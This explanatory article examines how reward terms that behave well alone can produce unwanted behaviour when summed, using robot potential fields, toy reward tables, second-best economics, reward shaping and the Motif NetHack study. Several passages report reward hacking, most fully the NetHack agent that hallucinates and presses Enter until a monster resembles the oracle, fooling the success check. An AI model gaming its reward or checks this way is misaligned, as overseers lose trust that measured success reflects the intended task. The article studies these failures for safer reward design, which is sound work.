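# How Reward Terms That Work Alone Can Fail Together in AI Training

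## What does it mean for reward terms to fail in combination?

In reinforcement learning, a developer scores what an AI system does and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score is usually the sum of several parts, called reward terms. A chatbot's answer, for example, may earn points for being correct, for keeping to a format and for staying short. A compositional failure occurs when each term works well when used alone in training, but the sum produces unwanted behaviour that none of the terms would have produced by itself. The same pattern occurs in machines that don't learn, where the arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand.

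### A robot that stops short

A robot moves along a line from 0 towards a goal at 10. The goal pulls it forward with a constant strength of 1. An obstacle at 6 pushes it away with strength 4/d², where d is the robot's distance from the obstacle. A controller adds the pull and the push, taking their directions into account, and moves the robot in the direction of their sum at a speed proportional to the sum's size.

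At 0, the obstacle is 6 units away and pushes back with strength 4/36, or about 0.11, against the pull of 1, so the robot advances on a net push of 0.89. At 3, the net push has dropped to 0.56. At 4, the obstacle is 2 units away and pushes back with 4/4 = 1, which cancels the pull. If something nudges the robot to 5, the repulsion rises to 4 and sends it back, and if it is nudged to 3, the stronger pull moves it forward again. So the robot settles at 4, although neither rule contains an instruction to stop. Either rule alone would keep it moving, forward under the pull or away from the obstacle under the repulsion.

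Roboticists have known about this problem for decades. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, proposed steering by artificial "potential fields", in which the goal attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. He warned in the same paper that in a cluttered environment the summed field can hold a robot in a stable position before it reaches its goal. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, described the same trap where a way out exists, such as inside a U-shaped obstacle. Stopping there is harder to defend than on a line, where the robot has no way round the obstacle. Their robot, CARMEL, used the same force law as the example, with a constant pull to the target and repulsion that falls with the square of the distance. They also found that the repulsion from the two posts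 of a doorway adds up to a force pointing straight back from the opening, so the robot may turn away from a door it should go through. In a narrow corridor, where both walls repelled CARMEL at once, a jut in one wall set it swinging from side to side until it collided, though that failure depends on speed and control-loop delays as well as on the summed forces. Koren and Borenstein gave up potential fields altogether.

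The analogy with training has a limit. The robot adds fixed pushes and moves wherever they take it from its current position, while training adds scores and searches for behaviour with a high total. If we treat each push as the downhill slope of a landscape and add the landscapes, the height at position x is |10 − x| + 4/|6 − x|, which is 8 at the robot's resting place and 1 at the goal. The goal is the lowest point on the whole line, so a planner able to compare all positions would choose it. The robot gets stuck only because it follows the slope at its current position. Training can get stuck in a similar way, but it can also go wrong when the search succeeds, because the behaviour with the highest total may itself be unwanted.

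### Rewards, policies and returns

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the vocabulary with a thermostat that has to learn to hold a room at 70°F. Its *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action, here whether to turn the heater on or off at a given temperature. Its *reward* is a number that it receives at each step: 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target, 0 otherwise. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Over many trials the thermostat finds that heating a cold room brings in more reward, and the policy shifts that way. What it is trying to maximise is the *return*, the total reward that a policy can expect to collect:

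J(π) = E[r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …]

Here π is the policy, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For language models, the whole answer to a prompt usually counts as one action and earns one reward, so the formula simplifies to the average reward over prompts and answers.

A thermostat's reward comes from a thermometer, but language models need other sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model's output is then used as the reward. Another AI can make these comparisons instead of people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek built a reward model for helpfulness by having one of its earlier models judge each pair of answers four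 times, in random order, and keeping 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly ahead. When an answer has a result that can be checked, an ordinary program can compute what are called verifiable rewards, by comparing a final number with the known solution or by running code against test cases.

Most developers who want several things at once use a weighted sum:

R = w₁·r₁ + w₂·r₂ + … + wₙ·rₙ

Each r is a *reward term*, one scored component such as correctness or length, and each w is a fixed weight. Each term also has its own return, the amount of that term that a policy collects on average. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) calls building a reward from several components "reward composition". *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now often combine two or more program-checked rewards in a single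 training run. For instance, when a model makes a tool call (a request to another program), one reward may check that the call is right and another that it is properly formatted.

A sum of this kind sets an exchange rate between its terms, whether or not anyone chose it. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), a model that uses software tools can earn up to 3 points for safe and appropriate conduct, as judged by another AI, and up to 2 for well-formed output. It loses one point for every 400 tokens by which a turn exceeds 400 (a token is a word or a piece of one). A turn of 1,200 tokens therefore loses 2 points, as much as the model can earn for format.

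### A test for compositional failure

A behaviour counts as a compositional failure if people do not want it and it appears when a system optimises the joint objective but not when a system optimises any one term alone. The robot's halt at 4 fits this definition if we replace "optimises" with "steers by".

The requirement that people do not want the behaviour excludes trade-offs that developers knowingly accept. For example, DeepSeek's model had been mixing English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward term for the share of words in the target language. The term slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because it made the reasoning easier to read.

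The requirement about single terms excludes many more cases. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) studies models that handle images and text and can ask a clarifying question before answering a possibly dangerous request. The reward is a weighted sum of safety, helpfulness and efficiency, with a deduction for refusing harmless requests. When the researchers first reused reward terms from earlier work, the efficiency term outweighed another term and discouraged clarifying questions in exactly the risky cases that called for them. This does not count as a failure of combination, because the efficiency term gives more reward for fewer questions, so a model that optimised it alone would also stop asking.

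A second observation from the same work is harder to classify as a failure of one term or of the combination. When the weights on safety and on over-refusal were nearly equal, the model oscillated between refusing harmless requests and complying with unsafe ones. Each behavior can be explained by a single term, since refusing everything satisfies the safety term and complying with everything avoids the over-refusal penalty. The oscillation itself may well come from combining the terms. Only separate training runs on each term could settle this, which makes the test demanding in practice. Four terms require five runs, one for the sum and one for each term.

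The test is also looser than the definition in *Motif* (2023), the paper that named "misalignment by composition". *Motif* requires each reward to lead to aligned behaviour when a system optimises it alone, while the test above requires only that one particular bad behaviour be absent under each term. The robot passes only the looser test, because the pull alone would drive it into the obstacle.

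### Two senses of "accurate"

The claim that accurate reward terms can fail together has two readings, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. A term is *accurate in measurement* if it correctly scores the feature it names on every outcome the system can reach. It is *accurate in effect* if a system that optimises only that term behaves acceptably.

A reward term can be accurate in measurement without being accurate in effect, and vice versa. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) includes a word count in its reward, so an explanation of n words earns n/50, up to a maximum of 1 at fifty words. The count is always correct, but a model that optimised it alone could earn the maximum with any fifty words, even ones nobody would accept as a medical explanation.

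The opposite case, a check that is inaccurate in measurement but accurate in effect, comes from NetHack, a dungeon game that researchers use as a testing ground. One task gives a reward when the symbol for a character called the oracle is next to the player. A player who is hallucinating sees monsters as other characters, sometimes as the oracle, so the check can give the reward with no oracle nearby. Yet in the *Motif* experiments, the agent that optimised this check alone never found the trick, which emerged only after the researchers added another reward. The check alone was "accurate in effect" only in a weak sense, because the task is so hard that the agent made no progress, and a system that learns nothing from a term will not misbehave under it.

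What a case proves depends on what "accurate" means. If it means accurate in measurement, the word counter shows that an accurate term can produce rubbish on its own. If it means accurate in effect, the claim is much more troubling, because every single-term trial goes well but the joint run goes badly. The oracle task supports the claim in this second sense, but it doesn't show that terms which all measure correctly can fail together, because one of its terms measures wrongly.

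### Wrong terms and missing goals

A single faulty reward term can cause *reward hacking*, in which a model raises the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. In the last stage of training, it used preference-based rewards only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking. This kind of failure doesn't require a second term, so a long enough run on the faulty term alone should expose it.

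In other cases the objective leaves out something that people care about. The medical reward just described adds up length, variety of vocabulary and punctuation, with a deduction for very short answers. It has no term for medical correctness or safety, as the paper points out, and the model has to rely on its earlier training for its facts. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved that when resources are limited and optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the objective falls to its lowest possible value. Under conditions they specify, the overall value to people can also fall below any given level. In their example, a recommender system optimises advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but not the diversity of content or the well-being of the community, and overall value rises at first and then falls.

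Their result holds whether an objective has one term or several. The neglect would therefore appear under each term alone, so it is not a compositional failure.

Some compositional failures can be diagnosed as a missing goal, but only after the fact. If the behaviour with the highest total is unwanted, the total must leave out something that people want, and a complete objective for the oracle task would have ruled out hallucinated oracles. But a designer who had tried each NetHack reward separately would have seen no sign of the gap, because it made no difference until the rewards were combined. A missing goal also doesn't explain every failure. The robot's two rules include both things its designer cares about, reaching the goal and keeping clear of the obstacle, and the lowest point of their sum is the goal, yet the robot still stops at 4.

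## Why does optimising a sum of rewards not give the sum of the behaviours?

Unlike the robot on the line, a training run may find the policy with the highest total reward and still go wrong, because adding reward terms does not combine the behaviours that each term would produce on its own. A policy's total is the sum of what it earns from each term, but the policy with the highest total may behave like none of the policies that score highest on a single term.

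### Returns add for a fixed policy

Take a policy π and let it run many times without changing it. On every run, its total reward is the weighted sum of what the terms pay. Since the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, the same holds for the returns:

J(π) = w₁·J₁(π) + w₂·J₂(π) + … + wₙ·Jₙ(π)

Here Jᵢ(π) is the return from term i. Discounting makes no difference, because it shrinks all the terms at a given step by the same factor. If a chatbot earns 0.7 on average for correctness and 0.9 for format, and the weights are 3 and 1, its return is 3 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.9 = 3.0. The return is the same whether the badly formatted answers are all correct or all wrong.

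The equation holds for every policy, so a developer can track each term's return during training and add them to get the total. But training also has to compare policies and keep the one with the highest total, and that total may not equal the sum of the highest returns each term could reach on its own.

### The best total and the separate bests

To keep the notation short, let the weights be part of the rewards, so that the objective is simply r₁ + r₂. Let π₁ be a policy that is best for r₁ alone, π₂ one that is best for r₂ alone, and π\* one that is best for the sum. No policy can collect more of r₁ than π₁ does, or more of r₂ than π₂ does, and π\* is no exception:

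J₁(π\*) ≤ J₁(π₁)

J₂(π\*) ≤ J₂(π₂)

Adding the two lines gives

J₁(π\*) + J₂(π\*) ≤ J₁(π₁) + J₂(π₂)

The left side is the best value of the sum, and the right side is the sum of the separate best values. The two sides are equal only if both original lines are equalities, which means that π\* is best for both r₁ and r₂. Conversely, *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) proves that if one behaviour is best for two rewards, it is also best for every weighted average of them.

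Suppose a cleaning robot has three options. Vacuuming scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, standing still scores 0 and 10, and sweeping scores 7 and 6. The best scores on each term add up to 20, but the highest total for any one option is 13, from sweeping. The shortfall of 7 measures how far the two terms compete. It is not a problem in itself, since sweeping is probably what the owner wants. But sweeping is a third behaviour, not a blend of vacuuming and standing still. Neither reward alone would have selected it, so an engineer who had tested the robot under each reward separately would never have seen it sweep.

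Reward terms with no shortfall are nearly safe to combine, because every policy that is best for their sum is also best for each term. The exception is when a term has several policies tied for best. Suppose r₁ gives a reward of 1 for option A or C, and r₂ gives 1 for option B or C. A system trained on r₁ alone may settle on A, and one trained on r₂ alone may settle on B. Under the sum, C gets 2 while A and B get 1 each, so C is the only best choice. If people don't want C, the failure appears only when the terms are combined, even though they don't conflict.

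### A feature that both rewards keep and their sum loses

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof also give an example with four states. An agent starts in s₁ and must move to s₂, s₃ or s₄, where it stays. Each state has three numerical features. The reward [1, 0, 0] counts only the first feature and leads the agent to s₂. The reward [0, 1, 0] counts only the second and leads it to s₃. The third feature is 1 in both of these states. The sum of the two rewards, [1, 1, 0], leads the agent to s₄, where the third feature is 0. Their average, [0.5, 0.5, 0], also leads to s₄.

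Suppose a delivery company's program chooses between three routes, and the features are speed, cheapness and whether the route keeps to public roads. The motorway scores (10, 0, 1), the back lanes score (0, 10, 1), and a short cut across a farmer's field scores (8, 8, 0). If the program is rewarded for speed alone, it chooses the motorway, which beats the field by 10 to 8. If it is rewarded for cheapness alone, it chooses the lanes by the same margin. If it is rewarded for the sum of speed and cheapness, it chooses the field, which scores 16 while the other two routes score 10 each. The van stays on public roads in both single-term trials, so neither trial would lead the company to suspect that it needs a term for trespassing.

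In the oracle task in NetHack, one of the terms measured wrongly, so that task left open whether terms that measure correctly can also fail together. This example shows that they can. Both terms score their features correctly on every route, and each leads to acceptable behaviour when the program optimises it alone, but they fail when combined. The example is a toy, and it proves only that such failures are possible. But all it took was an option that does fairly well on both terms and has a drawback that neither term scores. A system with a very large range of possible behaviours, such as a language model, has more chances to find an option like that than a van with three routes.

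Krasheninnikov and colleagues would like any method of combining rewards to meet a requirement: if two rewards lead to the same amount of some feature, their combination should lead to that amount too. They use the example to show that addition fails this requirement. They propose an algorithm that meets it, but they point out that the requirement can backfire when both rewards lead to the same bad feature. Under the requirement, agreement between the two rewards counts as evidence of what people want. In the delivery case, that inference would be right only by luck, since neither reward gave any credit for staying on public roads.

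If the weights are positive, maximising a weighted sum does guarantee a Pareto-optimal policy, meaning that no other policy does better on one term without doing worse on another. Krasheninnikov and colleagues take this result from the economist John Harsanyi's 1955 work. The route across the field is Pareto-optimal for speed and cost. The guarantee covers only the terms in the sum, so it does not protect the farmer.

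### What a larger weight guarantees

When a trained system gets too little of something, the obvious remedy is to raise the weight on the reward term for it. The effect can be seen in a toy example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which an assistant chooses one of four flights. The flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours respectively. Suppose the assistant minimises the price in dollars plus w times the number of hours.

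| Weight w on each hour | Flight chosen |
|---|---|
| below 0.25 | $1, 9 hours |
| 0.25 to 1.33 | $2, 5 hours |
| 1.33 to 3 | $6, 2 hours |
| above 3 | $9, 1 hour |

As the weight on time rises, the travel time only falls. In general, raising the weight on a term never lowers that term's own return at the optimum, and the proof takes two inequalities.

Let the weight on r₁ go up from w to w′ while all other weights stay the same. Write K(π) for the weighted returns of all the other terms together. Let π be the best policy at the old weight and π′ the best policy at the new one. Since each is best at its own weight,

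w·J₁(π) + K(π) ≥ w·J₁(π′) + K(π′)

w′·J₁(π′) + K(π′) ≥ w′·J₁(π) + K(π)

Add the two lines. K(π) and K(π′) appear on both sides and cancel, and what remains rearranges to

(w′ − w)·(J₁(π′) − J₁(π)) ≥ 0

The first bracket is positive because the weight went up. The second bracket therefore cannot be negative, so the new policy collects at least as much of r₁ as the old one did.

The proof works because every term except r₁ cancels out, so it guarantees nothing about any other individual term. Suppose a model can answer in a cautious style, which scores (0, 0, 10) for correctness, brevity and safety, or in a blunt style, which scores (4, 3, 0). With all weights at 1, the cautious style has the higher total, 10 to 7. With a weight of 2 on correctness, the blunt style does, 11 to 10. Correctness rises from 0 to 4, consistent with the result. Brevity also rises, although its weight didn't change,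 and safety falls from 10 to 0. The inequalities imply that the weighted total of the other terms cannot rise, and here it falls from 10 to 3, but they don't determine which of those terms will fall.

A small change in weight can also produce a large change in behaviour. The two styles tie when the weight on correctness is 1.75, so raising it from 1 to 1.7 changes nothing, but raising it from 1.7 to 1.8 removes all the model's safety. A developer who raised the weight in small steps and checked the behaviour after each one would see no warning before the switch.

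Raising a weight guarantees even less about features that no term scores. The flight assistant's objective doesn't include departure time, so if the $2 flight left at three in the morning and the others left at noon, the assistant would switch to the night flight when the weight passed 0.25 and back to a daytime flight when it passed 1.33. A higher weight also doesn't guarantee more of what a term is supposed to measure. If an answer-checking program accepts some wrong answers, a higher weight on it guarantees at least as many accepted answers, but not necessarily more correct ones.

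Because the result assumes that training finds the best policy at both weights, developers can also use it to detect when training has not. If a developer doubles the weight on correctness, retrains, and finds that the measured return for correctness has clearly gone down, no trade-off between terms can explain the drop. At least one of the two runs must have missed its best policy, so the developer should look for the cause in the training process.

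### Adding an accurate term can make things worse

When an objective leaves out things that people care about, adding them one at a time can make the behaviour worse, even if every added term is accurate and has the right weight. Each addition brings the objective closer to what people want, but optimising a closer objective does not always produce better behaviour.

Let the true value of an outcome be r₁ + r₂ + r₃. Option X scores (5, 0, 0) on the three terms, and option Y scores (4, 4, −6).

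| Objective | Score of X | Score of Y | Choice | True value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 5 | 4 | X | 5 |
| r₁ + r₂ | 5 | 8 | Y | 2 |
| r₁ + r₂ + r₃ | 5 | 2 | X | 5 |

When a developer starts with r₁ and then adds r₂, the objective becomes more complete but the result gets worse. Y was always harmful, as its score of −6 on r₃ shows. Optimising r₁ alone avoided Y only because Y scored one point lower on r₁, for reasons unrelated to the harm, and adding r₂ removed that accidental protection.

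By the test from the first section, this is not yet a compositional failure, because optimising r₂ alone would also select Y, by 4 to 0. It becomes one if we add an option Z that scores (0, 5, 0). Optimising r₂ alone then selects Z, and optimising r₁ alone still selects X, each worth 5. The sum r₁ + r₂ is 5 for X, 5 for Z and 8 for Y, so optimising the sum selects Y, which neither term alone would select. The structure is the same as in the delivery example, with r₃ in place of the farmer's field.

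Economists have known about a closely related problem since 1956, when Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published their general theory of the second best. Welfare economists had listed conditions for an efficient economy, such as that each good's price should equal the cost of producing one more unit. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008), the conventional wisdom had been to satisfy these conditions wherever possible, even if the rest of the economy did not. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if something prevents one condition from holding, the others are in general no longer desirable, even if they can still be met.

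*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) recounts how Lancaster illustrated the point with an economy of three sectors. The first is competitive, the second is a monopoly that the government cannot change, and the third is a monopoly whose prices the government regulates. The best regulated price is generally higher than the cost of producing one more unit, which is the price the textbook rule would set. Roughly, this is because the second sector charges too much, so a third sector that sold at cost would be too cheap by comparison and draw in too many buyers.

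Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out the mathematics without the economics. A function F of several variables x₁ to xₙ gives the value to maximise, and a constraint G = 0 limits which combinations are possible. Write Fᵢ and Gᵢ for the rates at which F and G change as xᵢ increases. At the best point,

Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ for every i

In words, the rate at which one could exchange a little of xᵢ for xₙ without changing the value equals the rate at which the constraint allows the exchange. Now suppose something forces the condition for x₁ to fail, so that F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ, with k different from 1. Solving the problem again with this extra constraint gives a new condition for each of the other variables, with an additional factor that reflects the distortion in x₁. Unless that factor equals 1, the old condition is the wrong one to aim for. The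 factor equals 1 for all the other variables only if F and G are "separable", meaning roughly that the variables do not interact in certain ways. Wiens notes that economists regard separability as a special case.

Lipsey and Lancaster remarked in a footnote that their theory is about "all maximization problems", and Wiens mentions the optimisation of algorithms as one field where it might apply. The reward example is only an analogy to the theorem, because the theorem's planner knows the correct F but faces an obstacle, while in the reward example there is no obstacle but the objective is incomplete. Both problems arise because the parts interact. Each option in the reward example is a fixed bundle of scores, so the system cannot take Y's 4 points on r₂ without the −6 on r₃. If it could choose each score independently, adding r₂ would give it no reason to accept a worse score on r₃.

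*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a paper from the Mercatus Center, states a version of the theorem that is even closer to the reward case: when two or more conditions fail, fixing one of them does not guarantee an improvement. The paper also harshly criticises the theory's usefulness, describing it as "filling imaginary economic boxes". Some of that criticism applies to rewards too, because a developer who knows that an accurate term might do harm still doesn't know whether it will. The table above shows whether it does only because it includes r₃, the term the developer doesn't have. But the example does show that a developer can't assume by default that each accurate addition to an incomplete objective is an improvement.

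### Terms that pay for progress

Developers sometimes add a reward term for something they do not value in itself. An agent rewarded only at the goal has little to learn from, since it may wander for a long time before it earns anything. Extra rewards along the way can speed up learning, and researchers call this reward shaping.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal at the same time. In Randløv and Alstrøm's first experiments, the agent earned a reward when it headed towards the goal and lost nothing when it turned back. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, since it collected reward on the part of each circle that approached the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

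*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which a bicycle moves along a short chain of positions. Each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. To encourage progress, a designer adds 3 for each move toward the goal. A step forward now earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back still earns −1, so going forward and back again earns 1 in total. Without discounting, another round trip before reaching the goal always increases the total reward, so the best policy never reaches it.

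The progress term rewarded only real moves towards the goal, but optimising it did not produce the intended behaviour. An agent that optimised this term alone would also go round in circles, so this is not a compositional failure. The case is still relevant because it shows that adding rewards over time steps can cause trouble too. A reward that is sensible for a single step can add up to a high return for a ride that leaves the bicycle where it started.

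A designer might reply that the bonus was simply too large, and that a small one would help learning without changing the result. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that this is not a safe assumption. They distinguish between terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which people want because they lead to something else. The *value* of a state, in their sense, measures how much future reward an agent can expect from it, compared with the long-run average. An instrumental goal can have a high value and a low reward, like a dental appointment. They then consider a training reward r̂ that mixes the two:

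r̂ = (1 − β)·r + β·V\*

Here r is the true reward, V\* is the value under the best policy, and β is the share of value in the mixture. (Their definition also allows r̂ to be rescaled or shifted by a constant, which does not affect which policy is best.)

Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and arrives at the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the terminal goal, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state. The best policy under the true reward always moves on. The worst policy goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, for an average reward of −1.

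With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, one full cycle takes 102 steps on average, with 100 in the common state and one at each goal. Its total reward is −1 + 100 = 99, or about 0.97 per step. With the common state's value set at 0, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97 and the terminal goal about 99. If the training reward is 97% true reward and 3% value, it is 0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 97, or about 1.94, at the instrumental goal and very close to 100 at the terminal goal. The full cycle then earns (1.94 + 100)/102, or about 1.00 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 1.94 per step. The best policy under the training reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal forever, where its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible.

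The theorem shows that the same failure occurs for any share of value, however small, if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof shows that ε < β/3 and M > 9/β² are sufficient, but the calculation with 3% shows that the failure can occur long before those limits are reached. But for fixed M and ε, a small enough share does no damage. With the numbers above, the threshold is about 2%.

The weight on a term is therefore a poor measure of its influence. Under the mixed reward, the terminal goal gives about fifty times as much reward per visit as the instrumental goal, but the agent can visit the terminal goal only once in 102 steps and can collect the smaller reward at every step. Marklund and colleagues say to watch for this combination of high-reward states that the agent cannot visit often and high-value, low-reward states where it can remain. Here too, a separate run that optimised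 value alone would reveal the problem, because the agent would also stay at the instrumental goal.

Value can enter the reward without anyone adding it on purpose. When people compare two short clips of behaviour, they may prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the standard method for training a reward model assumes that they judge only the rewards within the clips. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this forward-looking way, the method learns value instead of reward when it has unlimited comparisons between single steps from the same state. This corresponds to a share of 100%. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of the two.

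Something similar happened in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent was trained to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* using a learned reward. To finish the level, the agent had to climb a ladder and fetch a key. The reward model gave credit for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues expect the pattern to occur more widely. They give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist that keeps asking a patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, and never moves on to the longer periods that a cure requires. Their theorem covers only the three-state environment, and they leave a more general version to future work.

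### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

The trouble with the bicycle's bonus was that the agent gained points for approaching the goal and kept them when it rode away again. If it had to pay the points back, circling would earn nothing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, for example a number that rises as the goal gets closer. When the agent moves from s to s′, add the bonus

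F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. To see the effect on the return, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The return discounts the bonus at step t by γᵗ, so the bonuses add up to

[γ·Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²·Φ(s₂) − γ·Φ(s₁)] + [γ³·Φ(s₃) − γ²·Φ(s₂)] + …

The positive part of each bracket cancels the negative part of the next, so after T steps only γᵀ·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the infinite sum is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent starts, so every policy's return changes by the same amount. The best policy therefore remains the best, and the order of the others stays the same. Klassen points out that policies that were nearly best also remain nearly best.

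Klassen repairs the bicycle example by giving the four positions along the chain potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal a potential of 9. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now carries an extra penalty of 3. Going forward and back again gives −1 + 3 − 1 − 3 = −2, the same as without the bonus and extra penalty. A ride from the first position to the goal earns 9 extra points, whatever route the bicycle takes.

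The three-state environment shows how much the form of a bonus matters, even when the information in it is the same. Giving the agent a small share of V\* for being in a state led to the worst possible policy. But V\* is also a natural choice of potential. Klassen notes that if the potential equals the value of each state under the best policy, the best achievable return from every state becomes zero, which makes learning easy. An agent that stayed at the instrumental goal would then get no bonus, because its potential would not change from one step to the next (with no discounting, as in the three-state example).

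Ng and colleagues also proved a partial converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, any additional reward that does not have this form may change the best policy. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses of the wrong form. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus proved a theorem similar to their basic result in 1975. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, by Wiewiora, later showed that for several common learning algorithms, a bonus of the right form leaves the goal unchanged and produces the same updates as using the potentials as the agent's initial estimates of how good each state is.

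That is also why the method cannot fix reward terms in general. It suits terms that are only meant to guide learning, whereas developers add terms for brevity, safety or style to change which policy is best. The method is especially limited for language models when a whole answer counts as one action, because the bonus then depends only on the potential of the prompt and the potential at the end. If the end potential can differ between finished answers, the bonus may change which answer is best, and the guarantee no longer holds. Otherwise, every answer to a prompt receives the same bonus, however long, unsafe or badly written it is.

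## How can one reward give an agent the means to exploit another?

The last section compared the best policies under different rewards, mostly assuming that training would find them. A real agent may lack the skill to find the best policy under a reward, or to find the reward's loopholes. A second reward can give it that skill. *Motif*, by Martin Klissarov, Pierluca D'Oro and colleagues, introduced the phrase "misalignment by composition" for the main known case, the oracle task in NetHack.

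### Turning game messages into a reward

In the computer game NetHack, the player explores a dungeon that is different in every game, fights monsters, looks for food and tries to fetch an amulet from the bottom. Some tasks in the game reward only a distant goal, so *Motif* adds a second reward based on a language model's knowledge of the game.

About 10% to 20% of the game's screens show a short message, such as "The door opens." or "You kill the newt!" The researchers collected messages from agents at various stages of training and formed 500,000 pairs. They asked the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, which message in each pair suggested more progress, and it could answer "none". In the prompt, they told it to prefer agents that maximise the game score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. The language model only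 compared messages and never chose a move in the game.

From these choices the researchers trained a reward model, which gives each message a score r. Its estimate of the probability that the language model prefers message a to message b is

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

Two messages with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and a lead of one point raises the chance to 73%. Before using the scores as rewards, the researchers rescaled them to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, dropped those below the median, and divided the rest by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the current game. A message worth 1 point the first time is therefore worth 1/8 the second time and 1/27 the third. When the researchers omitted this division in another task, the agent fell into endless loops, pursuing objects it had no action for using, a trap similar to the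 ladder in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

For the oracle task, the combined reward was

R = 0.1 · r(message) + 10 · r(task)

The task reward is 50 for success and 0 otherwise, so a success adds 500 to the total. A message with a score of 1 adds 0.1 the first time and at most about 0.12 in total, however often the agent repeats it. If we ignore discounting, the agent would need more than 4,000 different messages of this kind to match one success. The learned reward can therefore guide the agent until it starts succeeding, after which the task reward dominates.

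### An oracle on the first level

The oracle is a character several levels down, and an agent has to fight and explore to get there. The scoring program checks the map and records a success when the oracle's symbol is next to the agent.

An agent trained on the task reward alone never succeeded. An agent trained on the learned reward alone played sensibly but never found the oracle either. An agent trained on the sum of the two succeeded in about 30% of games. A later section uses these three rates to calculate an interaction effect. Before this result, no one had reported meaningful progress on the task without giving the agent human demonstrations.

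The researchers watched the successful games and found that the agent almost never left the first level. It stayed there for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold, ate the corpse and began to hallucinate, which made monsters keep changing their appearance. The agent then found another monster and, instead of attacking as usual, stood beside it until that monster happened to look like the oracle. The program counted the task as complete because the oracle's symbol was next to the agent.

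A reader of D'Oro's blog post about the result, *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack*, doubted that this could work so often. NetHack has about 385 kinds of monster, so a player would have to stand next to one for about 137 turns to have a 30% chance of seeing the oracle, and a beginner's character would rarely survive that long. One of the paper's two lead authors looked again at the agent's behaviour and found that pressing the Enter key changes the hallucinated appearances without advancing the game clock. The monster cannot attack in the meantime, so the agent can keep pressing Enter until the oracle appears. The strategy relied on both this quirk of the game's controls and the flaw in the check.

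### How the learned reward brought the flaw within reach

According to another comment on the post, the agent discovered the strategy of hallucinating by trial and error. The language model did not suggest it, and its preferences only shaped the reward. The learned reward helped by making the agent better at the game. An agent trained on this reward alone killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer than one trained on the game score. The most highly rewarded messages include reports of kills and the prompt to eat a corpse on the floor, so an agent that pursued them would often be standing over something it had just killed, with the option to eat it.

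An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an unskilled agent has a 1% chance of surviving until a mold appears, a 10% chance of then killing it, a 10% chance of eating the corpse and a 0.1% chance of leaving the next monster alone for long enough. The chance of the whole sequence is one in 10 million. The agent will most likely never complete it in a million games of training, so it will have no reward to learn from. Now suppose the learned reward raises the first three chances to 50%, 90% and 50% but leaves the last one unchanged. The sequence will then occur about 225 times in a million games, and each time the agent will receive a reward of 500 that it can learn from.

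The learned reward probably played no part in the last step, since it favours killing monsters over standing beside them. But a kill earns very few points compared with a success, so once the agent had found its first few successes by chance, the task reward alone was enough to teach it to hold back.

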